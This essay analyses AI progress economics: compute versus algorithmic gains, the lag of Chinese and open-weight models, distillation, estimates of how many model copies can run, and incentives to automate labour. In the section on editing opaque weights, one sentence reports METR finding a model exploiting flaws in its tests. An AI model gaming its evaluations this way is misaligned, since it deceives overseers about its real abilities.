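Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared individual models instead of yearly trends. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute with the 6*ND* formula and fitted

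$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \text{constant} + 0.79\,\log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon_{\text{model}}$$

Here *y* is the score after a correction for guessing, and *C* is training compute. The term δ measures progress that all developers share by a given period, ν measures a developer's own lasting advantage (its "secret sauce"), and ε is the part of an individual model's score that the other terms don't explain. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

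Dividing an effect by 0.79 gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The last of the study's three periods has an effect of 0.69 relative to the first, equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so shared progress was equivalent to increasing compute roughly 3.5× a year. This is close to the lower estimates of software progress, though it leaves out improvements that developers kept to themselves.

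Those private advantages can be large. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as efficiently. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show whether they had any advantage. Among models from the same developer, efficiency also differed 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues conclude, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. They compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared the first model to score at least 15% with the smallest later model to do so. The table shows how much each factor changed the logarithm of the odds:

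| Factor | Best models: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest models above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute alone would have produced more than the whole gain at the frontier. By the study's estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B but was less efficient for its date and developer.

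### Why methods matter more for small models

Minitron 4B did slightly better than Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. With small developers included, the compute needed to score 15% fell about 8,000-fold. Methods and data must account for all of this improvement, because compute was falling.

Part of the contrast with the frontier therefore comes from which models are compared. Shared progress adds 0.7 in both columns because the formula assumes it helps models of every size equally. A 7.5-fold gain looks small next to a 5,000-fold rise in compute but large next to a 50-fold fall.

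Small models might also benefit more for practical reasons. Developers can repeat experiments on them many times, and a small model can learn from a larger one. Mertens and colleagues count such "teacher models" as part of a developer's secret sauce, which makes a distilled model look very efficient. In their direct test, developers of smaller models appeared more efficient, but the result wasn't statistically significant.

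### How far to trust the result

Compute also dominated at the frontier on a second benchmark, of difficult mathematics problems, where its share was 73% to 75% and shared progress was worth 11×. But the study leaves out reasoning models because it has no data on the compute they use to answer questions. Adding the ten excluded models made frontier progress less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. The data also ends in March 2025, before most of the gains from reasoning models.

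The study's compute figure for GPT-4.5 is particularly weak. It is an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's assumptions about GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply no more than about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation. With that figure, the same formula would still attribute most of the 2.5-point gain to compute, but 2.2 points instead of 2.9.

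The 7.5× estimate is less robust. All of the gain comes between the first and second periods, with none in the third. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only 2.2×, and the uncertainty is wide enough to include no shared progress. Splitting those models by size gives 1.7× for the smaller half and about 51× for the larger half, the opposite of what one would expect if methods mattered mainly for small models. These samples are small, but the results show that the regression can't reliably separate compute from progress over time.

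### Old methods on new chips, and new methods on old chips

Dividing credit into shares also assumes that each input would have made the same contribution without the other. In 2017, the LSTM was still a standard design for language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that by 2023 methods had become 3,360 times as efficient, measured at the scale of a typical notable model. If the same ratio held at Astra's scale, a developer using 2017 methods and all 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would get a model that 2023 methods could match with 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventy-fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.

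The real result would probably be worse. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, and an LSTM processes text one token after another, so it would be hard to keep 100,000 GPUs busy training one. The developer would also have no way to train the model to reason.

Now suppose the developer has today's methods but only 2017's chips. Dividing Astra's compute by 4.3 for each of nine years leaves about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-2. The model would be far better than GPT-2, since nanochat beat GPT-2 with about a fortieth of that compute. It would still be weak by current standards. Minitron 4B, which used slightly more compute, scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 85% for GPT-4.5.

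Many of today's methods would also be unavailable. A developer can't distil a large model that nobody could afford to train, or get good synthetic data from a poor model.

Taking away either compute or better algorithms removes most of the progress, so the two losses add up to more than 100%. Growth accounting avoids this by using logarithms, but that works only if the gain from better algorithms is the same at every scale. Suppose compute rises 1,000-fold, and a new algorithm multiplies effective compute by 10 at the old scale and by 100 at the new one. Effective compute then rises 100,000-fold in total. If the algorithm comes first, it gets credit for a 10-fold gain and compute gets credit for the remaining 10,000-fold, or 80% of the total on a logarithmic scale. If compute comes first, its share is only 60%, because the other 20% requires both compute and the new algorithm.

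Mertens and colleagues looked for this effect by letting the return to compute change over time. The return was somewhat higher in the two later periods, as we would expect if methods were scale-dependent, but the increases weren't statistically significant.

### Three questions that need different answers

People use the same percentages to explain past gains and differences between developers, and to predict what would happen if one input stopped growing. Growth accounting is designed to explain past gains. It supports the view that compute was a major contributor to them, and often the largest, until early 2025.

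Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among major developers. These shares depend partly on how much compute differs between developers. If every developer had the same amount, compute would explain none of the variation, however important it was. Compute also can't explain how GPT-5 matched Grok 4, since GPT-5 used much less of it.

Neither kind of share shows what would happen if compute stopped growing. Mertens and colleagues infer that frontier progress might slow significantly. That is plausible, but researchers would then have more reason to look for better methods and less compute for experiments, and the regression can't show whether they would find those methods faster or more slowly. Chinese developers provide the closest to a real test, since US export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

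### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI reports that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Chinese chips has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site.

The difference in capability between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the difference in compute might suggest. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 145 in July 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August with about 14 times as much training compute.

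Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and recent comparisons often measure the lag of open-weight models rather than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which advocates open source, uses METR's time horizons to estimate a lag of 4.4 months.

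In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

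The measured lag depends heavily on the tests used. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared to match American models only two months older. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some private ones, which are harder for a developer to train for.

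CAISI's chart also shows the gap between the two countries widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that independent measures show a roughly constant gap. The private tests are still a good reason to take the eight-month figure seriously. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the lag of open-weight models in cyberattack tasks shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026.

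Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). A gap of that size can still take months to close when many models have similar scores, though it can seem trivial when scores are compared directly.

A lag of a few months is roughly what growth accounting predicts. If a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute but equally good software, its lag in years is ln 10 divided by ln *g*<sub>E</sub>, which is about 10 months if effective compute grows 15-fold a year and 7 months if it grows 50-fold. Because the frontier moves so quickly, a developer can have much less compute than the leader and still be only months behind. Most of the measured lags are shorter than 7 months, though, so Chinese developers are probably making up for part of the disadvantage in some other way.

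### Learning from larger models' outputs

Epoch AI's essay considers whether such developers could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' outputs. Chinese developers do invent useful methods. For example, DeepSeek introduced a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt at a problem with other attempts at the same problem. But the leaders can copy published methods too, and they have more compute for experiments.

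Training on a stronger model's outputs mainly helps the developers who are behind. The essay tentatively estimates that it reduces the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the reduction is threefold, the expected lag falls to 4 to 5 months, which is close to several of the measurements. This agreement is only suggestive, because tuning models for benchmarks would also make the lag look shorter.

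Chinese developers appear to use American models' outputs on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three of them of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fudan University, 2026). In September it linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot alone, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

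Those numbers don't show how much the models gained. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that an outside developer usually receives only the text of an answer, without the teacher model's probabilities for every possible token. Beren Millidge argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that such text mostly gives a model a cheap starting point for reinforcement learning, and that the reinforcement learning produces the big gains in capability. Millidge also thinks Chinese experts could write data of similar quality, but at a far higher cost than using models. On this view, losing access to American models would raise Chinese developers' costs more than it would limit what they could eventually achieve.

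Recent delays suggest that access to American models matters. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' stronger safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has reportedly begun using Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy.

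### What happens if developers lose access to chips

Chinese companies have been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, US rules have required a licence for data centres abroad to supply these companies with large amounts of computing power. Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented chips. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas access. Constantin calculates that this would delay its next major model, Kimi K4, until around mid-2027.

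Growth accounting gives a similar figure. If compute stopped growing fivefold a year while software progress continued at 3× to 10×, effective compute would grow 41% to 59% as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. An improvement that used to take six months would then take 10 to 15 months. If American developers kept up their pace, a company progressing half as fast as before would fall another six months behind every year.

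The match shouldn't count for much. Moonshot would lose compute it already uses, which is worse than a halt in compute growth, and it would have less compute for finding better methods. But it is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, so it may never lose access completely. The forecast is second-hand, and tougher safeguards against distillation are also slowing the company, so the effect of the chip rules will be hard to isolate.

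Chinese developers' record so far shows how well a company can do with less compute than the leaders, but not how well it could do without growth in compute, because Chinese training runs have been growing too. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had widened, but not dramatically, which it thinks may be why the gap in capability has stayed fairly stable.

An industry-wide halt in compute growth would probably be harder to offset than the compute limits on Chinese developers have been. Chinese developers can learn from stronger models that others have paid to train, whereas the leading developers would have to find every improvement themselves.

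## Why it matters that AI can be copied and edited

A halt in compute growth would affect both training and running AI models, because the same chips do both. Once a developer has trained a good model, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first. Developers can also edit a model, test the edited version and go back to the old one if the change was a mistake. Copying lets developers get more skilled work by adding chips, and editing makes trial and error easier, so both could speed up AI progress.

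### The copying argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A developer pays to train a model only once.
2. Copying the model costs almost nothing, because a trained model is a file of parameters.
3. Each copy has every skill of the original.
4. Running a copy takes only chips, electricity and the buildings that house them.

If all four hold, the supply of skilled work can grow as fast as the supply of chips, rather than only as fast as children grow up and finish their education.

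In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined software copies of human brains, called uploads, which could start work immediately without a childhood or job training. Suppose one upload is a contract lawyer who will make a copy whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. Copies then multiply until the pay for contract lawyers falls to that minimum, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers could be copies of one person.

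In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson described the level to which pay would fall. Leaving out a small premium for attracting competitors, the wage *w* is

$$w = h + \frac{F}{n}$$

where *h* is the cost of the hardware that runs one worker, *F* is the cost of training a worker for the job, and *n* is the number of trained copies. For people *n* is always 1. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, puts the cost of raising an American child to 18 at $216,000 to $252,000, before any professional training. Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, which is about $3,300 per copy if xAI runs 150,000 copies and $49 if it runs 10 million. Counting experiments and abandoned models might multiply both figures by ten, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

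Economists already had a theory of goods like this. Paul Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), distinguished rival inputs, which only one user can have at a time, from nonrival ones, such as a design, which any number of people can use at once. Let *X* be the rival inputs to production and *A* the stock of ideas. A company that builds a second identical factory needs twice as many machines and workers, but it can use the same designs again, so

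$$F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X)$$

Doubling the rival inputs, *X*, is enough to double output, and if the nonrival inputs, *A*, improve as well, output more than doubles. Romer counted a person's skills as rival because a person can't be in two places at once. Training a model moves skills from *X* to *A* because the model can be copied, and only the chips remain rival.

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky (2021) argues that copying could also make economic growth accelerate. For most of history, more people had more ideas, which raised output, which in turn supported more people. This feedback loop ended when richer families began having fewer children, and a machine that copied people would restore it. In one example, 100 people each produce one unit a year and have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. Making one more copy takes ten units. If the number of new ideas grows in proportion to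 the population, output grows 15.5% in the first year and 38% in the tenth. By then it is more than eight times its starting level, compared with 1.6 times without copying. The example leaves out the possibility that ideas get harder to find. If they do, Karnofsky notes, progress speeds up only if the population grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

In January 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the argument to companies. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google with a million copies of its best engineers, and copies of its chief executive in place of its 30,000 middle managers. The company could also copy a whole team that works well together, as Hanson had suggested for uploads. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay is roughly right about how such firms would work.

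The third premise is true of today's models, but less useful than it sounds. A copy of Google's best engineer would remember years of work on Google's code. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it doesn't retain what it learned on one job for the next unless someone saves its notes or trains it on them. A million copies of such a model are like a million new hires with the same excellent education. But the notes can also be copied, so a company can give every copy the same ones.

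### How many copies the training chips could run

The simplest estimate of the number of copies uses the chips that trained the model. To estimate how many human-level AI systems could run when they first appear, *Counting AGIs* divides the available compute by the compute needed to run one system. Dario Amodei has suggested reusing a training cluster to run millions of instances of the finished model.

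Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and writing one token takes about 2*N*. If the chips do as many operations as they did during training, they can therefore write 6*ND*/2*N*, or 3*D*, tokens. If training took *T* seconds and each copy writes *s* tokens a second, then

$$\text{copies} = \frac{3D}{T s} \times \frac{u_{\text{run}}}{u_{\text{train}}}$$

where the last fraction compares the chips' utilisation when running the model with their utilisation in training. With 20 trillion training tokens, the chips can write 60 trillion tokens in the time that training took. Over 90 days, that is 7.7 million tokens a second, enough for about 150,000 copies at 50 tokens a second if utilisation stays the same.

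Utilisation usually falls when a model moves from training to use, because writing text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) assumes utilisation of 5% to 30% for running models. If utilisation drops from 30% in training to 10% in use, the 150,000 copies become about 50,000.

The number of copies that the training chips can run depends on how much text the model trained on. The model's size cancels out of the formula, since a larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run. If GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP all went into four months of pretraining at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same chips could run about 320,000 copies before any correction for utilisation. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, they could run 3.2 million. Developers who train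 a smaller model on more text therefore get more copies from the same chips.

### Estimates of the agent population

A copy that writes 50 tokens a second may do more or less work than one person, so Denain and colleagues convert tokens into work in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses METR's tasks, on which GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. The 150,000 copies would write about 670 billion tokens a day, which equals the output of 2.8 million people by the first method but only 80,000 to 830,000 by the second. The second method is more convincing because it compares finished tasks, though it covers only tasks that the model can do.

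In October 2025, Epoch AI applied both conversions to OpenAI, which it thought was using about 480,000 H100-equivalents to run models. From those chips and from the number of ChatGPT messages, it estimated that GPT-5 was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. This gave a central estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate covers the whole industry. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They calculate how many chips the memory could supply, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent that runs nonstop works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee.

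| Estimate | Hardware | Agents at once | Equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-chip arithmetic | Chips for one 90-day run on 20 trillion tokens | 150,000 | 80,000 to 2.8 million, by tokens |
| Denain and colleagues (2025) | OpenAI's chips for running models | – | 7 million, by tokens |
| Li and Bye (2026), top models | All AI chips from 2025 to 2027 | 30 to 170 million | 140 to 700 million, by hours |
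| Li and Bye (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same chips | 1.9 billion | 8 billion, by hours |

The figure of 30 to 170 million agents comes from *The Epoch Brief*. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The two approaches agree fairly well. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers will sell about 130 million H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027, so Epoch AI's range for top models is equivalent to 0.2 to 1.3 agents per H100-equivalent. The Astra calculation gives 1.3 to 13 for the 250,000 H100-equivalents at OpenAI's Abilene site. Cutting utilisation to a third lowers this to about 0.4 to 4, which overlaps with Epoch AI's range.

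Both 2026 figures are upper limits because they are based on using every chip to run agents. If companies used only a fifth of the chips for agents, they could run 6 to 34 million top-tier agents. Counting hours also treats an hour of an agent's time as equal to an hour of a person's, although agents work faster and the quality of their work varies. Buyers may not want that much work from models with today's weaknesses, and Li and Bye consider demand the main uncertainty.

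The capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw computing power. It grew 4.6-fold in one year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). At that rate, the capacity to run agents doubles about every five and a half months. Each unit of arithmetic capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of the year as at the start. Chips that run agents also need fast memory and fast connections to one another, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) counts these as well as arithmetic.

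No country's workforce has ever grown at a rate like that. But the figure covers a single year, when buyers were moving to a much better generation of chips. The number of agents can also grow at a different rate from capacity. It will grow more slowly if developers move to larger models or let them think for longer, and faster if software becomes more efficient.

### Running costs

Copying a model is nearly free, but running the copy costs far more. At 0.2 to 1.3 agents per H100-equivalent, and at the rental prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, a top-tier agent costs roughly $1 to $15 an hour. Running it nonstop would cost $10,000 to $130,000 a year, which is cheap for the hours of about four employees.

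Supply is also tight. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to the June *Epoch Brief*. Agents are a large part of the reason. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people on OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. Most of the agents' tokens are text they have already seen, such as a codebase or the record of their earlier steps. To avoid processing this text again, the chips keep intermediate results in memory, which is already in short supply. The 2*N* rule doesn't account for this memory, so it overstates how many agents with long records a given set of chips can run.

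Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the assumption that a developer would use its training cluster to run millions of instances. A company that wants a better model next year also needs chips for experiments and the next training run, so running copies leaves fewer chips for research. This is a fair criticism of calculations of how many copies the training chips could run, but it matters less in practice because the leading companies have many more chips than they need for one training run.

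The cost of running copies of a model limits how many a company can use at once, but a person is rarely cheaper on tasks the model can do. Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do an equivalent task for $1 to $10. The cost of a given level of performance has fallen quickly since then.

### Shared mistakes

Copies of an AI may all make the same mistake, whereas different people tend to make different ones. Hanson noted in 1994 that "reduced diversity of thought" could put a family of copies at a disadvantage in creative work, though in fields like contract law customers might prefer a standard worker with a known reputation.

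Statistics shows how serious this could be. Suppose a company averages the judgments of *n* copies, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. The average is then as accurate as one from a smaller number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between copies' errors, ρ, is 0.2, ten copies are equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges, and a million copies to only about 5. The 0.2 is made up for illustration, but for any positive ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/ρ.

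Developers can reduce the correlation by giving copies different instructions and information, training them differently, or mixing models from several companies. Correlation also matters less if a computer can check the answers. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 independent attempts, and a program that recognises the right answer can pick it out. This is another reason to expect faster progress in mathematics and programming than in work that needs judgment.

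More copies don't help with a task that the model can't do at all, because every copy lacks the same ability. For example, frontier models still fall short on the open-ended parts of Epoch AI's own work. But if a developer adds the missing ability, it does so for every copy at once, which no profession can do for its members.

### Coordination and waiting

A million copies can't finish one project a million times as fast. Sotala quotes Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs on several processors. If a fraction *f* of the work can go on in parallel, then *n* workers speed up the whole by

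$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If 90% of a project can be done in parallel, ten copies of an AI finish it 5.3 times as fast as one. A million copies finish it just under 10 times as fast, because the remaining 10% still takes just as long. According to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, limits on parallel work could similarly slow progress in AI research, even with millions of virtual researchers.

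One reply, which Sotala takes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, is that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. A company with a million copies could work on thousands of separate projects. This applies better to fields with many independent questions, such as testing drug candidates in simulations, than to fields where each step depends on the last. Running each copy faster would also shorten the sequential thinking, but not the wait for a crop to grow or a patient to recover.

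Advocates of the copying argument also expect copies to coordinate better than people do. Large human organisations lose efficiency partly because employees have their own interests and misunderstand one another. Sotala suggests that copies could share the same goals, and Patel imagines them exchanging internal representations instead of words. That remains speculative. Today's agents mostly exchange text, and two agents with the same parameters won't have the same understanding of a project if they have read different files.

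Physical work is harder to automate quickly. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that developers can copy software almost instantly, but manufacturers have to build each robot from physical components. Even if software for manual work became excellent overnight, the number of robots would limit how fast that work could be automated.

### Editing a model

Because a model is a file of numbers, a developer can edit it as well as copy it. The usual method is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A developer can fine-tune one copy and then replace all the others with it, whereas a hospital that adopts a new procedure has to teach every surgeon separately.

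Developers can also merge models. The simplest way is to average the corresponding parameters of two models fine-tuned from the same original, such as one for law and one for medicine. The merged model sometimes keeps much of both skills. Averaging doesn't work for two models trained separately from random starting points, because parameters in the same position play unrelated roles in the two models.

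Patel hopes for a much more ambitious system, in which a central model sends out specialised copies and then reabsorbs everything they learned. It might do this through written summaries, shared internal representations or "surgical modification of the weights". Developers can already use written summaries and train a model on records of its copies' work. If the central model could learn well from millions of copies, it could gain more work experience in a day than a person does in a lifetime. Distillation is a cruder way of transferring skills.

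The developer can also save a model before changing it and restore the saved version if the change goes wrong. Hanson and Sotala both thought this would matter for uploads. For example, an employer could save a worker who was rested and motivated, and return to that version whenever the worker got tired. Agents already work a little like this, since every new session starts from the same parameters, however long or confused the last one became.

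### Trial and error on identical copies

Researchers can run unusually well-controlled experiments on AI because they can save versions of it and make identical copies. A school testing a new teaching method has to compare different pupils, whose ability varies for many other reasons. By a common rule of thumb, detecting an improvement of *d* standard deviations takes about 16/*d*² people in each group. To detect an improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation, the school would therefore need about 1,600 pupils in each group, and it might wait a year or more for the results.

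A developer can instead make one change to a model and give the same tasks to the changed and unchanged versions. The two versions have the same history, so the change is the only systematic difference. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 52% takes about 10,000 attempts by each version, by the same rule. If an attempt takes ten minutes, a thousand copies of each version can finish in under two hours. The attempts should cover many different tasks, since repeating a few tasks thousands of times shows only whether the change helps with those tasks.

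Sotala describes a larger version of this process, following an idea from Carl Shulman. A digital mind could make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, try a different modification on each, test them intensively and delete those whose changes were harmful or useless. This is natural selection with much shorter generations and an experimenter who chooses what counts as success. Patel applies the same idea to companies. A successful firm today can't reproduce its culture and expertise, because they exist in particular people. An automated firm could copy everything and let the better versions win customers, though competition in the market would take as long as it does now to show which versions were better.

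Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun set 77 records in less than two years, partly because they could test each idea in minutes. A university that changed its curriculum after each graduating class would need most of a century to make 77 changes.

These advantages are smaller when a developer wants to test a training method rather than a finished model. Two training runs with the same method can produce slightly different models because the starting parameters or the order of the examples differ. So the developer has to repeat the training several times, paying for each run, to tell a real improvement from luck.

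### Why opaque weights limit editing

Language models are harder to edit than ordinary software, partly because nobody can read them the way programmers read code. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) says it is "still largely mysterious" how and why neural networks work, and notes that the models behind current agents have hundreds of billions of parameters. A developer who wants to correct a model's bad habit usually can't find the parameters responsible, because one parameter can affect many skills and one skill can involve a huge number of parameters.

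This weakens the editing argument much more than the copying argument. Copying requires only enough hardware, but nearly all the other advantages on Sotala's list, apart from faster hardware, depend on how easy the mind is to modify. Sotala thought that designers could deliberately build an AI to be easy to understand, and that uploads would be harder to edit because they would inherit the brain's complexity. Language models have turned out more like the uploads, because developers design the training process but not the details of what it produces.

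Developers mostly edit models indirectly, by choosing examples and rewards, training the model, and checking the result. Teaching one skill can damage another, and a merged model can lose abilities that both of the models it was made from had. Developers can undo such damage by returning to a saved version, but only if someone notices it. The tests they use also determine which behaviours they select for. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting flaws in its tests, a behaviour that careless selection on test scores would strengthen.

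Sotala argues that progress would still be possible without understanding, through a systematic search of similar designs. Recent AI progress supports this, since reinforcement learning has produced large gains even though no one can explain in detail how the resulting models reason. But a search without understanding needs more trials, so each trial has to take little time and compute. Fine-tuning and small experiments meet that condition. Replacing the model's basic design doesn't, because the old parameters generally won't fit the new design and the developer has to start training again. At the frontier, that takes months and most of a very large data centre, and a million copies of the old model don't make the new one train faster.

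## The economic incentive to automate labour

Investors fund frontier AI mainly because they expect it to do work that employers now pay people to do. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts employers' worldwide spending on labour at about $50 trillion a year. That is about half of world output and more than employers spend on anything else. Developers whose AI can substitute for workers could earn part of this sum. This prospect attracts investment, which developers spend on chips and researchers to produce more capable models that can replace more labour.

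Much of the $50 trillion spent on labour each year pays for physical work, which software needs robots to do. But AI doesn't have to replace all labour for the incentive to be large. One percent of the total would be $500 billion a year, several times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn together. It is harder to estimate how much of the value AI companies could keep.

### Competition for the wage bill

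In August 2026, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki explained the reasoning to Fortune (2026), saying that if Claude does a programmer's work from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". This is plausible because a trained model can be copied cheaply to serve any number of employers.

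AI companies could earn much less from automating work than employers now pay workers to do it. Suppose AI can do an $80,000 job with $8,000 worth of computing. A company with no competitors could charge nearly $80,000. If several companies can offer the same service, competition pushes the price towards $8,000 and customers keep most of the saving. At that price, AI companies' revenue would match the workers' former wages only if employers bought ten times as much of the work.

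Competition is already lowering prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so growth in use outweighed the cuts by about ten to one. Brunicki expects more pressure from specialised models that companies build on cheap open-source systems. The best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by only about four months this year, which leaves developers little time to charge a premium for a new ability. Competition therefore reduces the profit from each model, but gives developers that want high prices a reason to train the next one quickly.

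Anthropic projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, less than 1% of the $30 trillion market it describes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. Such market estimates are poor forecasts. In 2019, for example, Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion by valuing all the miles people travel by private car and public transport.

### How quickly employers adopt AI

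A company will replace labour with AI only if the AI's work is good enough to be worth checking. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

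Raising an AI agent's success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% could turn a loss into a large saving. Suppose an employer spends 10% of a project's usual cost on instructing the AI and checking its work, and pays a person to start again whenever the AI fails. Leaving out the price of the AI itself, the agent raises the average cost by 7.5% at the lower success rate and reduces it by about 31% at the higher one. Small improvements may therefore bring in little revenue until the success rate exceeds the share of the usual cost spent on instruction and checking (10% in this example), after which demand can grow very quickly.

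Surveys show much slower change across the economy. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup found in the third quarter that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos, which comes closest to measuring substitution, one in five said AI now did work they used to give to a coworker or contractor. They may have delegated only a few tasks without replacing anyone, so the figure doesn't measure job losses.

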